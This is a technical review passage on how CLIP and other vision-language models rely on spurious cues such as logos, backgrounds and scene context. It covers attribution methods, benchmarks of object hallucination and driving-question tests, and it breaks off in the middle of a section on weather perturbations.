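Suppose the four captions in a batch describe two garbage trucks from different companies, a cat and a bridge. For one of the truck pictures, a network that only recognises trucks might produce scaled scores (S/τ) of 3, 3, 0 and 0, which give the right caption a probability of 48%. Even perfect truck recognition could not raise this above 50%, because it raises the scores of both truck captions equally. If the network also reads the company's name and the right caption's score rises to 5, its probability becomes 87%, and the loss for matching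 this picture to its caption falls from 0.74 to 0.14.

CLIP's training objective rewards the model for using anything in the picture that helps identify the caption. A name on a truck is good evidence for that task, and becomes a spurious cue only when someone uses the embeddings to distinguish types of truck.

CLIP models are commonly used to classify images in two ways. Text-based classification compares the image with phrases such as "a photo of a garbage truck" and needs no further training. The other method trains a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings of labelled images, so correlations in those images can also influence the result.

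### Attribution for a similarity

An ordinary attribution map explains one output for one image. The similarity of two images depends on both, since a logo in one picture contributes only if something in the other resembles it. BiLRP, an extension of LRP, therefore scores pairs of features, one from each image. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, write the similarity and its explanation as

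y = Σₖ Φₖ(x) Φₖ(x′), BiLRP(y) = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′)).

Φₖ(x) is the k-th number in the embedding of image x, and LRP(Φₖ(x)) is the map that divides this number among the parts of x. The operator ⊗ multiplies every score in one map by every score in the other.

For example, suppose two pictures each show a truck and a logo, and their embeddings are (1, 3) and (2, 2). Their similarity is 1 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 8. Suppose also that LRP attributes the first number in each embedding entirely to the truck. It splits the second number in the first picture's embedding into 2 for the logo and 1 for the truck, and attributes all of the second number in the other embedding to the logo. The two trucks then contribute 1 × 2 = 2 to the similarity, the two logos contribute 2 × 2 = 4, and the first picture's truck paired with the second picture's logo contributes 1 × 2 = 2. These add up to 8, and half of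 that comes from the two logos.

Two images of 224 × 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pairs of pixels between them, so Kauffmann and colleagues add up the scores by patch and draw lines between the patches that contribute most.

Grad-ECLIP, from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, explains the match between an image and a text. In a transformer, CLIP's image embedding comes from one extra token, the class token, which collects information from the patches. In the last attention layer it receives a weighted sum of the patches' value vectors vᵢ. Grad-ECLIP scores patch i as

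Hᵢ = ReLU(λᵢ Σ_c w_c vᵢ_c),

where w_c is the gradient of the match S with respect to entry c of that sum. The factor λᵢ measures how closely the patch fits what the class token is looking for, on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhao and colleagues use it in place of the attention weight because CLIP's attention weights single out very few patches. The formula includes the value vectors, which a drawing of raw attention leaves out, but the ReLU discards evidence against the text.

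The attribution map changes with the text. In a snowy scene, "holding" gives high scores around a person's hands, while "standing" gives them around the legs and on some upright sticks in the background. The same calculation can also score the words of a caption. From maps of a few bananas, Zhao and colleagues infer that CLIP relies more on the yellow colour than on the curved shape, though it seems to use the shape in a pencil sketch. Recolouring the photographs would be a better test, because a banana's colour and shape occupy much the same pixels.

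### Annotated X-rays

Kauffmann and colleagues simulated a COVID-19 detector from early in the pandemic, when positive scans were scarce. They trained a classifier on embeddings from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP further trained on radiology images and their captions. All 342 positive scans and 193 of the negative ones came from a GitHub collection, and the other 2,597 negative scans came from NIH.

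The classifier reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive and negative scans) of 88.6%. It classified every NIH scan in the test set correctly, but reported COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 negative scans from GitHub, or 40%. With so few scans, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 59%. The false positive rate over both sources together was an unremarkable 14%.

BiLRP traced the similarity between pairs of positive scans to written annotations on both. It did not use the diagnosis or source of any scan, which is its main advantage over comparing error rates by source. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the classifier inherited PubMedCLIP's reliance on text and so could not properly separate the positive and negative scans from GitHub.

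This is plausible, but BiLRP explains the embeddings rather than the classifier's decisions. The classifier's training data provides another explanation, because 62% of the GitHub scans in it were positive and none of the NIH scans were. This is the same confounding as in the detectors that DeGrave and colleagues examined, and a better encoder might not have prevented it.

### Logos on trucks and people with fish

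The experiments on ordinary photographs are stronger because they include an intervention. Kauffmann and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish eight kinds of truck and van in ImageNet, using embeddings from CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. The last two models learn without captions or labels by giving similar embeddings to two altered versions of the same picture, such as two crops. The baseline was a network of the same design trained on labels.

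BiLRP showed that CLIP's similarity score for two pictures of garbage trucks relied on a logo in the lower left corner, while the scores from SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the truck. The researchers then inserted a logo into every test picture, so that its presence no longer helped identify the class.

The researchers did a similar test with 16 kinds of fish, keeping only the pictures with people in them and rebalancing the classes. In one pair of pictures, all three models based the similarity on the people and ignored the fish, and CLIP concentrated on faces.

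| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, only pictures with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Supervised baseline | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The logo lowered CLIP's accuracy by 4.5 percentage points and the baseline's by 0.6. Anders and colleagues had earlier found a watermark in VGG-16's attribution maps for garbage trucks. Like the baseline, VGG-16 was trained on labels, and the watermark did it little harm.

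On fish, Barlow Twins lost 7.5 points and SimCLR 3.6. CLIP lost 2.7, close to the baseline's 2.0, so the table gives little evidence that its focus on faces was harmful. The pictures with people may also have been harder in general, and the baseline's loss is a rough estimate of that effect.

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to the training methods. Names and faces help CLIP to find the right caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins have to match two crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle is enough for that. This explanation fits the results, though CLIP was also trained on different pictures. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds* (2022), an earlier comparison of many networks, also supports it, reporting that contrastive training, the kind used for CLIP and SimCLR, made networks less sensitive to the foreground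 relative to the background.

Kauffmann and colleagues repaired CLIP by removing the feature maps in an early layer that responded most to text. Accuracy on trucks was then 85.2% on the original pictures and 85.0% with the logo. They argue for repairing the shared model because otherwise every developer who builds on it has to fix the same fault. But a model that cannot read is at a disadvantage when the text matters, such as when a sign distinguishes a bakery from a pharmacy. It is therefore hard to know in advance which cues are spurious for a shared model.

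### Components instead of places

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, attribute CLIP's output to components inside the network rather than to places in the image. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite an internal representation **x** as a sum of a few reusable patterns:

**x** ≈ Σⱼ aⱼ**v**ⱼ + **b**.

Each pattern **v**ⱼ is a direction in the representation, aⱼ is the strength of that pattern in the current picture, and **b** is a constant. The autoencoder has 30,000 components and uses at most 64 per picture. To name a component, software collects the pictures that activate it most strongly and finds the label that fits them best.

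The contribution of component j to the match y between image and text is approximately

Rⱼ = aⱼ ∂y/∂aⱼ,

which is gradient times input, applied to components instead of pixels. In deletion and insertion tests, these scores identified influential components better than the logit lens did. The logit lens is a popular method that compares **v**ⱼ directly with the text and ignores how active the component is in the picture.

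Dreyer and colleagues used the scores to look for mistakes. They first computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each component's contribution to a class over real examples. They then searched for pictures of other things that CLIP confidently matched with the class name, and flagged any component whose contribution R gave a value of (R − μ)/σ above 3. For example, a component that responds to lettering might normally add 0.010 to the match, with a standard deviation of 0.005. If it adds 0.030 in a picture of something else, the value is 4, so they would flag it.

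After people inspected the flagged components, the search yielded more than 220 failures of four kinds. The first involves class names with two meanings, such as "crane". In the second, CLIP splits a compound name, such as "Egyptian cat", into its parts. In the third, the image contains the written class name, and in the fourth, it contains something that often appears with the object.

The researchers then measured how well CLIP ranked real examples of a class above these distractors. Text-based classification resisted spurious correlations better than linear classifiers trained on the image embeddings, but it did much worse with ambiguous class names and words written in the images. Larger CLIP models did better. Putting the class name in a phrase such as "an image of…" helped more with written words than with double meanings.

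The first result is to be expected, because a linear classifier learns whatever correlations the labelled dataset contains, while a phrase does not depend on that dataset. The comparison may still exaggerate both differences because of how the researchers found the distractors. Fifty of the spurious correlations came from *Spurious Features Everywhere*, which had looked for pictures that mislead classifiers trained on ImageNet. The ambiguous names and written words came from a search through the mistakes of text-based classification.

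Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma in the ISIC 2019 photographs, using embeddings from WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for skin lesions. Two of the components that contributed most to "not melanoma" predictions responded to a red or pink hue in the background. When the researchers made the pictures redder, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, and accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The classifier missed about twice as many melanomas, but the average of the two accuracies fell by only about 3 points.

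A hue can cover the whole photograph, so a map of important regions would be unlikely to reveal it. To reduce the classifier's dependence on redness, Dreyer and colleagues retrained it on embeddings with random amounts of the red component added. Extra redness then lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points instead of 20.6. The retrained classifier still used the component, but now as evidence for melanoma, which would be legitimate if the component responded to redness of the lesion itself.

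### Hiding a whole region at once

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2026), in *Concept Regions Matter*, introduce Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI). It hides all similar patches together, so it can also detect a cue that covers many of them, such as the sea:

1. Run the image through CLIP and take the final embedding of every patch. A common version of CLIP, ViT-B/16, has 14 × 14 patches.
2. Sort the patches into seven clusters with similar embeddings, such as water, bird and rock.
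3. For one cluster, set the attention scores of its patches to minus infinity in every layer. Their attention weights become zero, so no other token can receive information from them.
4. Record the fall in the match with the text, Δsₖ = s − sₖ, and repeat for the other clusters.
5. Give every patch in cluster k the score wₖ = Δsₖ / Σⱼ Δsⱼ.

One example is a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, which CLIP named correctly because of the water around it. To illustrate the scoring with made-up numbers, if the match is 0.30 and falls to 0.22 without the water, to 0.28 without the bird, and not at all without anything else, the water scores 0.8 and the bird 0.2. The choice of seven clusters matters little, since the results were stable with anything from three to ten, according to the supplement to *Concept Regions Matter*.

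These steps, like the removal of single tokens, don't require a replacement for what is removed. The deletion test, however, replaces up to half of the pixels with random noise. The table gives the areas under CLIP's ImageNet accuracy curves.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 |
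| CCI | 0.181 | 0.418 |

When CLIP had to place the right photograph for a caption among its top five guesses, the deletion score was 0.106 for CCI and 0.267 for Grad-ECLIP (lower is better). The tests suit CCI because it also works by hiding content and measuring the resulting drop, but the margins are large.

### How many errors come from the background

Agarwal and colleagues used CCI to sort CLIP's mistakes. They outlined the object with a segmentation program and counted an error as background-driven if the map for the wrong answer overlapped the background rather than the object. They applied this to CounterAnimals, a benchmark that divides animal photographs into an easy and a hard set according to CLIP's accuracy. The hard set is supposed to test CLIP on unusual backgrounds.

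CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background caused a similar share of the errors in both sets, 6.2% and 7.3%. That amounts to 2.0% of all easy pictures and 3.4% of all hard ones, which accounts for only a tenth of the difference in error rate. In most errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

These figures are evidence that not every fall in accuracy comes from a background shortcut. But they probably understate how much CLIP depends on backgrounds, partly because they exclude the water ouzel, which CLIP identified correctly. Also, if CLIP fails to recognise an animal because its usual surroundings are missing, the map for the wrong answer may well highlight the animal.

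Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR as a more controlled test. They took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes and had an image-editing model place every object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. They then varied the object's size, position and viewpoint, for a total of 396,000 pictures. Changing only the background lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 by 23.8 percentage points on average. The drop ranged from almost zero for some classes to more than 50 points for others.

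The table covers five of the 18 models in the comparison. B and H are network sizes, and the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels. The shares of all pictures are calculated from the published error rates.

| Model and training data | New backgrounds, share of errors | New backgrounds, share of all pictures | Resized objects, share of errors | Resized objects, share of all pictures |
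|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 14.0% | 7.3% | 38.2% | 29.8% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 15.6% | 7.5% | 33.9% | 25.4% |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 23.6% | 10.4% | 50.7% | 38.4% |
| ViT-B/16, DataComp | 14.2% | 6.3% | 30.5% | 22.2% |
| ViT-H/14 at 378 pixels, DFN | 15.9% | 5.5% | 30.4% | 18.5% |

Making the object smaller had by far the largest effect, which fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks rely more on the background when the bird takes up less of the picture. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that larger models do not solve the problem. That holds for the share of errors that are driven by the background, but the large DFN model made the fewest such errors in this table as a share of all pictures, because it made fewer errors overall. They also recommend smaller patches, which helped a great deal with the DataComp training data but helped only for resized objects with OpenAI's.

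### The Background Influence Ratio

Maliha and Hougen, in *CIGMA*, measure reliance on the background in vision-language models that answer in words, InternVL2 and two versions of LLaVA. They compare the probabilities a model gives to all classes before and after an edit, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. FIG is the divergence after removing the foreground, BIG is the divergence after removing the background, and the Background Influence Ratio is

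BIR = BIG / (FIG + BIG).

A value above 0.5 means the background had more influence than the foreground. In one set of results, FIG was 0.285 and BIG was 0.021, so the ratio was 0.07.

That low value came after CIGMA removed some of the model's attention heads. An attention layer has several heads, each with its own set of attention weights. CIGMA switches off each head in turn, measures how much BIG falls, and then permanently removes the 16 heads that lower it most. *CIGMA* reports that this reduced background reliance by 79.5% to 88.1% and raised accuracy by 7.6 to 24.8 points on three standard datasets of small images.

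The ratio's weak point is its definition of the foreground. Software picks the foreground, without anyone marking the object, by looking for a small region that preserves the model's prediction when everything else is removed. If a model recognises cows by the grass, that region will tend to cover the grass, and the ratio will be low even though the model is using a shortcut.

Accuracy on Waterbirds does not depend on this definition. Removing the heads raised InternVL2's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 68.9% to 86.2%, and its average accuracy from 87.4% to 91.8%. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao et al., 2026) reports that removing background concepts from CLIP's own embeddings raised worst-group accuracy by 22.6% on a similar test.

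### When a patch carries information from elsewhere

Attention lets a transformer's patches exchange information at every layer, so the representation of a patch may not describe that patch. Methods that score patches usually assume that it does. By the last layer, a patch on the side of a truck could encode the presence of a logo in the corner of the image. If the class token then collects this information from the truck patch, a map of the last layer will highlight the truck, and someone looking for shortcuts would wrongly take the map as evidence that the model relies on the truck itself.

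In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) measured this leakage between the parts of an object. In pictures of birds, for example, they trained one linear classifier to predict features of the head, such as the shape of the bill, from patches on the head, and others to predict the same features from patches elsewhere on the bird. Part specificity is the average precision for the right part minus that for the wrong ones, so it should be large if each patch describes only itself.

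A small difference does not necessarily mean leakage, because the colour of a bird's wing helps predict the colour of its head. The researchers therefore compared two ways of isolating a part. In late masking, the network processes the whole picture first and they select the part's patches afterwards. In early masking, they block attention between parts in every layer, so no information can leak between them.

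| Part specificity for CLIP | Late masking | Early masking |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.025 | 0.062 |
| Faces | 0.040 | 0.272 |

With late masking, the wrong part of a face was almost as informative as the right one. The other networks showed the same pattern, including some designed to keep information local. The gap is wider for faces, probably because it is harder to predict a smile from a hat than a head from a wing.

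The experiment measured leakage only within an object, so leakage from a background or logo into the object could be larger or smaller. It also shows that a classifier can extract the information from the wrong patch, but CLIP itself may not use the information from that patch.

The objection applies to some methods more than others. It applies fully to Grad-ECLIP's image maps, which score the value vectors of the last attention layer. BiLRP traces contributions back to the pixels through the layers where the patches exchanged information. CCI groups patches by their final embeddings, which may already be mixed, but it then blocks the chosen patches in every layer, much as early masking does. Inserting a logo into the picture, as Kauffmann and colleagues did, avoids the problem because it changes the image before the network processes it.

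Another answer is to build networks in which information cannot leak. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Inherently Faithful Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, had already proposed a model that learns to select regions of an image and bases its prediction only on them. *Metonymy in vision models* tests a related two-stage design on chest X-rays, which requires roughly twice the computation. The most predictive part overlapped the area that radiologists had marked in 76% of cases, compared with 58% for the one-stage version. However, the two-stage design also tends to produce larger parts, and any overlap counted as a success, so their size may explain some of the improvement.

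## Vision-language models that report objects suggested by the scene

Unlike CLIP, many vision-language models answer in words, so a user can ask whether a photograph contains a fire hydrant. These models can miss an object in an unusual place, or report one that is absent from a scene where people usually find it.

### From image patches to a written answer

In a typical design, a vision encoder (often CLIP's image network) turns the picture's patches into tokens, and a small network called a projector converts these into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then receives one sequence containing its instructions, the image tokens and the question. It writes the answer one token at a time, each token being a word or part of a word. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, write the probability of a whole answer as

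p(y | I, q) = Πₜ p(yₜ | I, q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where I is the image, q the question and yₜ the t-th token of the answer. Every token can depend on the whole image, the question and the text so far. Nothing in this formula restricts a "yes" about a hydrant to the image tokens that show the hydrant, so the tokens that show the road can contribute too.

### Two errors from one cue

Suppose a street scene adds 2 to the log odds of "yes" and a warehouse scene subtracts 2. A visible hydrant adds 1, and the absence of one subtracts 1. The model answers "yes" when the total is positive.

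| Scene | Hydrant present | Hydrant absent |
|---|---|---|
| Street | 3, "yes" | 1, "yes" (wrong) |
| Warehouse | −1, "no" (wrong) | −3, "no" |

Both errors occur because the scene counts for more than the hydrant. If the hydrant counted for 3 instead of 1, all four answers would be right. As with the crosswalk, relying on the scene is sensible when the object is hard to see. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) reports that a fitting scene helps models name an object, even when noise covers it, and that an unfitting scene interferes.

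In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) show that GPT-5 makes both errors. It missed a prominent train in an office and reported a ball on a baseball field that had none. They also took 50 questions from POPE, a standard test of whether models can tell if an object is present, and asked about a different object while keeping each picture and its correct answer the same. For example, instead of asking about a bat on a baseball field, they asked about a vehicle that was also there, and instead of asking about an absent truck in a rural scene, they asked about an absent sheep. Four models, including GPT-5, got 96% to 100% of the original questions right but only 56% to 60% of the new ones, where guessing would give 50%.

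Li and colleagues attribute the drop to context because the pictures were identical. But the objects were different, and some of the new ones may have been harder to recognise. For example, a model could have mistaken the cow in the rural scene for a sheep. Their larger benchmark, which has 2,000 questions about COCO photographs, at least makes object size an unlikely explanation, since GPT-5 found 94% of large objects in POPE but 84% of those in this benchmark.

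The best of the 18 models, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered 80% of the benchmark's questions correctly, and GPT-5 answered 79%. GPT-5 rejected 89% of the absent objects but found only 71% of those present. The test may be slightly unfair to GPT-5 because Li and colleagues used it to choose the present objects. They gave GPT-5 a list of the other things in the picture and kept the objects it did not predict would be there.

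### How SpurLens finds cues

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens* (originally titled *Seeing What's Not There*), search for such cues without human labels for them:

1. GPT-4 proposes 32 things that often appear with the target object. Further questions to GPT-4 remove parts of the object itself, such as the screen of a laptop, and cues that are hard to detect, such as sunlight.
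2. OWLv2, a program that finds objects from a description in words, searches every picture for each cue. The picture's score is OWLv2's highest confidence in any match, or zero if it finds none.
3. For each cue, the software selects the 50 or 100 pictures with the highest scores and as many with the lowest.
4. The model under test answers three differently worded yes-or-no questions about whether the target object is in each picture.
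5. The software subtracts the share of "yes" answers in the low-scoring pictures from the share in the high-scoring ones, and keeps the cue with the largest gap.

The method measures missed objects using pictures that contain the object, and false reports using pictures that don't. Llama-3.2, for example, recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. It also reported a hydrant seven times more often in streets without one than in random pictures without one. LLaVA's strongest cue for "bird" was a feeder, which resembles how ImageNet classifiers label bird feeders "hummingbird".

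Hosseini and colleagues tested five models on COCO and two sets of ImageNet pictures. The table shows how often each model answered "yes" on COCO, averaged over the kinds of object.

| Model | Object present, with cue | Object present, without cue | Object absent, with cue | Object absent, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
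| Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

Recognition fell by 10 to 20 percentage points without the cue. False reports were about 5 to 23 times as common when the cue was present, though they were still a minority of answers.

People who checked a sample of COCO pictures agreed with the detector about the cue in 93% of them, so detection errors probably explain little of this. Choosing the largest of many gaps exaggerates the average, although the gaps exceeded those of a random baseline. Pictures with and without a cue may also differ in other ways. For example, a hydrant photographed away from a road may be smaller, partly hidden or an unusual model.

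Hosseini and colleagues partly addressed this last problem by removing, in three of the models, the tokens that covered the object before the vision encoder processed them. On COCO, the models still reported the object in 35% to 40% of pictures with the cue and 15% to 16% of those without it. These rates are higher than in the table, perhaps because the models had never received pictures with missing patches, or because the shape of the gap revealed the object. On a completely black picture, the rates were 0% to 5.5%, so a language prior can explain only a small part of the false reports.

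Prompts did not solve the problem. An instruction to focus on key details and ignore misleading backgrounds raised LLaVA's rate of false reports in pictures with the cue from 12.5% to 24.6%. A prompt naming the strongest cue lowered Qwen2-VL's rate from 9.5% to 4.8%, but also made it miss more objects.

Some of the bias is already present in the vision encoder. Simple classifiers trained on the encoder's output had an average recognition gap of about 6 points, similar to Qwen2-VL's on the same pictures. However, these classifiers could also have learned correlations from their own training pictures.

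### MM-SpuBench and an attempt at unlearning

*MM-SpuBench* (2024) covers more kinds of cue. Its 2,400 multiple-choice questions fall into nine types: background, texture and noise, co-occurring objects, relative size, colour, orientation, lighting, viewing angle and shape. It uses pictures that CLIP misclassified but for which the right class was still among its higher-ranked guesses. GPT-4V wrote questions that describe the object through its surroundings. For a picture of a boot in a bathroom, the question is what someone is holding upright next to the hygiene products, and one of the wrong answers is "A container for liquids".

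GPT-4V scored 80.9%, GPT-4o 78.0% and LLaVA-v1.5-7B 33.7%, where random guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o did better on questions about background (80.6%) than on those about relative size (60.9%). A wrong answer is only weak evidence of a shortcut, because the benchmark has no matching picture without the cue. The indirect wording also makes the questions hard for small models, and GPT-4V may have had an advantage on questions it wrote itself.

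*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds on both benchmarks. One version of its method, PURGE, finds cues much as SpurLens does. It then trains the model to keep answering "yes" when the object appears without the cue, and to stop when the cue appears without the object. The simplest form minimises

−E_keep[log P(yes)] + λ E_forget[log P(yes)],

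where the two averages run over those two sets of pictures and λ sets the strength of the forgetting. The best results came from a variant that penalises a "yes" relative to its probability in the original model.

On three sets of pictures that showed the context but not the object, the original model reported the object 56% to 65% of the time. After unlearning, it did so 12% to 23% of the time. Qwen3-VL-8B's score on *MM-SpuBench* rose from 73.8% to 88.7%, and Qwen3.5-9B's from 60.1% to 64.3%. The paper does not claim to have found a unique cause of the learned associations.

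The size of the improvement is uncertain. The initial rate of false reports is far higher than in Hosseini and colleagues' results, although one of the three sets was selected in a similar way. Qwen3-VL-8B also scores only 79.1% on POPE before unlearning in this paper, whereas Li and colleagues measured 98% on their small sample. If the original models did poorly partly because of the question format, the extra training may have fixed their difficulty with the format as well as the shortcut.

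### Tracing a word to a region

The evidence so far is behavioural. It shows how answers change with the picture or the question, but not which parts of the picture led to a particular answer. Attribution methods for generated text can identify those parts for one word at a time.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, present a method called EAGLE that divides a picture into about 64 regions. For a chosen word and a set of regions S, it computes

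F(S) = p(word | only S visible) + 1 − p(word | S hidden),

while keeping the question and the preceding text fixed. If a region alone gives "dog" a probability of 0.7, and hiding it lowers the probability to 0.2, its score is 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5. EAGLE first picks the region with the highest score, then the region that adds most to it, and so on. For 64 regions this takes 2,080 steps.

EAGLE also estimates how much a word depends on the image. It records the word's probability as regions are added in this order, subtracts the lowest value from each, and adds up the differences. For example, probabilities of 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8 give 0 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.6. A word that stays at 0.9 scores zero and probably comes from a language prior. A "ball" inferred from a baseball field also depends on the image and can score high, so a high score does not establish visual grounding.

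For object words in captions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, EAGLE scored 0.811 on insertion and 0.213 on deletion. The best scores among three other methods were 0.577 and 0.317. These tests favour EAGLE because it optimises for much the same thing that they measure. EAGLE takes about seven minutes per explanation, compared with five seconds for the fastest alternative.

Chen and colleagues then applied EAGLE to wrong yes-or-no answers about objects. They looked for the regions that pushed the model away from the correct answer and removed them until the model changed its answer. With at most 10% of the regions removed, EAGLE corrected about twice as many errors as the best alternative method. EAGLE traced LLaVA-1.5's report of a nonexistent snowboard to a surfboard. InternVL3.5 missed a spoon partly hidden by a fork, but recognised the spoon after they removed the head of the fork.

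Neither example is a clear scene shortcut, because one involves similar objects and the other involves an obstructed view. A behavioural test would have recorded only a false report and a missed object. To link EAGLE's maps to SpurLens's results, researchers would need to check whether the regions behind false reports usually contain the suspected cue.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering are harder to explain, because a region may affect the answer through earlier words. Yuan and colleagues' method, VTRACE, estimates the direct contribution of every token to every later one and puts these numbers in a matrix W. It then adds up all direct and indirect paths:

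R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + …,

where γ controls the weight of longer paths. With γ = 1, if a patch contributes 0.5 to the word "badge" and "badge" contributes 0.4 to the answer, that path adds 0.2. In one picture, an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 patches by direct contribution, but 2nd when VTRACE counted every path.

Yuan and colleagues also found that earlier methods rank text tokens too high relative to image tokens, which could make an answer based on the picture look as if it came from a language prior. In tests on Qwen3-VL-8B that altered only the image, VTRACE averaged 0.631 on insertion and 0.327 on deletion, about 7% and 9% better than earlier methods. These tests keep the model's written reasoning fixed, so if the model has already written that there is a ball, "yes" may remain likely after the ball's region is removed. Testing whether the region was necessary requires having the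 model answer again from the start.

### Where the strongest models stand

Most of the models in these experiments are small or have since been surpassed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 newer ones in November 2026. Its 544 questions form 136 groups of four similar ones, and more than half include a picture. The questions are meant to be easy for people, but at least one earlier model had answered each of them incorrectly.

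The five best models, from OpenAI and Google, answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On a stricter test, where a model passed a group of four questions only if it answered each one correctly on all four tries, they averaged 86%, and GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%. If errors were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would pass only about 61% of the groups, so the errors tended to recur on the same questions.

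Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers from all 18 models. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting (23%). An AI judge assigned these causes, and a second judge agreed on 84% of cases. More reasoning effort did little to improve perception. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score on visual questions from 66.8% to 69.9%, compared with a rise from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also reports consistent weaknesses.

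These results show that models still make perceptual errors, but not that shortcuts cause them. A model can miscount overlapping keys without relying on a misleading cue. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise, which looks more like a language prior than a visual shortcut. Kelly and colleagues did not compare the same objects in usual and unusual surroundings, so their results don't show how often the strongest models still make the two errors that SpurLens measures.

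## Driving questions answered without using the road scene

A typical driving test for a vision-language model pairs a photograph from a car's front camera with a question, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. Many of these questions are easy to guess without the image. "Yes" is a cautious answer about headlights at any time of day, and "going ahead" is usually right about what another car is doing. A model can therefore score well from a language prior alone. It could also use a visual shortcut, such as answering "yes" to every question about a dark picture.

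### Black images in DriveBench

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions about 19,200 frames. The researchers tested 12 models on the original images, versions with 15 kinds of corruption (such as fog, motion blur or a failed camera), and completely black images.

The table shows accuracy on two kinds of multiple-choice question. One asks what another road user is doing, and guessing would be right about 33% of the time. The other asks what the car carrying the camera will do next, and guessing would be right 25% of the time.

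| Model | Other road user, clean | Other road user, black | Own car, clean | Own car, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% | 25.5% | 24.0% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% | 36.5% | 40.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 32.5% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 56.5% | 30.0% | 23.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% | 33.5% | 24.0% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% | 26.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% | 23.0% | 36.5% |

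The first four models answered questions about other road users about as accurately without the picture as with it, and well above chance in both cases. This is strong evidence of a language prior. The picture may have changed some of their answers, but it did not make them more accurate overall. The questions about the car itself are less informative because most models were close to chance even with the picture.

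Models can answer without the road scene partly because the questions name a camera and give the object's coordinates in the frame. Xie and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL-7B's answers varied with these details even when the pictures were black. A model can also be right often by guessing a common answer. In the dataset they started from, "going straight" was the answer to about 79% of the questions about the car's own movement, so they resampled the questions to make the answers more balanced.

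Phi-3 and Qwen2-VL-72B scored below chance on the first kind of question, possibly because they often declined to answer, which is reasonable when the picture is black.

Open-ended questions are even easier to answer without the picture. GPT-3.5 gave GPT-4o's driving advice 75.8 out of 100 when GPT-4o had the picture and 73.2 when it did not. Generic advice, such as keeping a safe distance, suits most road scenes, so a high grade is weak evidence that the model used the picture.

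Some models also recognised that a picture was corrupted, but this did not affect their answers. LLaVA-1.5 identified the type of weather corruption in 62% to 70% of cases, depending on the model's size, but answered "going ahead" under every corruption.

### Changing the weather

Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, ask more directly whether answers follow the scene. Their benchmark has 520 images and 26,788 yes-or-no question-answer pairs. Software derived the correct answers from existing labels for weather, time of day, traffic lights and objects. They tested six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters in several ways:

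- replacing the picture with a blank one
- adding synthetic fog, rain or snow to 24 clear scenes
- rewording the question without changing its meaning
- negating the question, for example by asking whether headlights are *not* necessary

These are the results for the weather questions, all with the picture. The rewording column is 100% minus the reported consistency.

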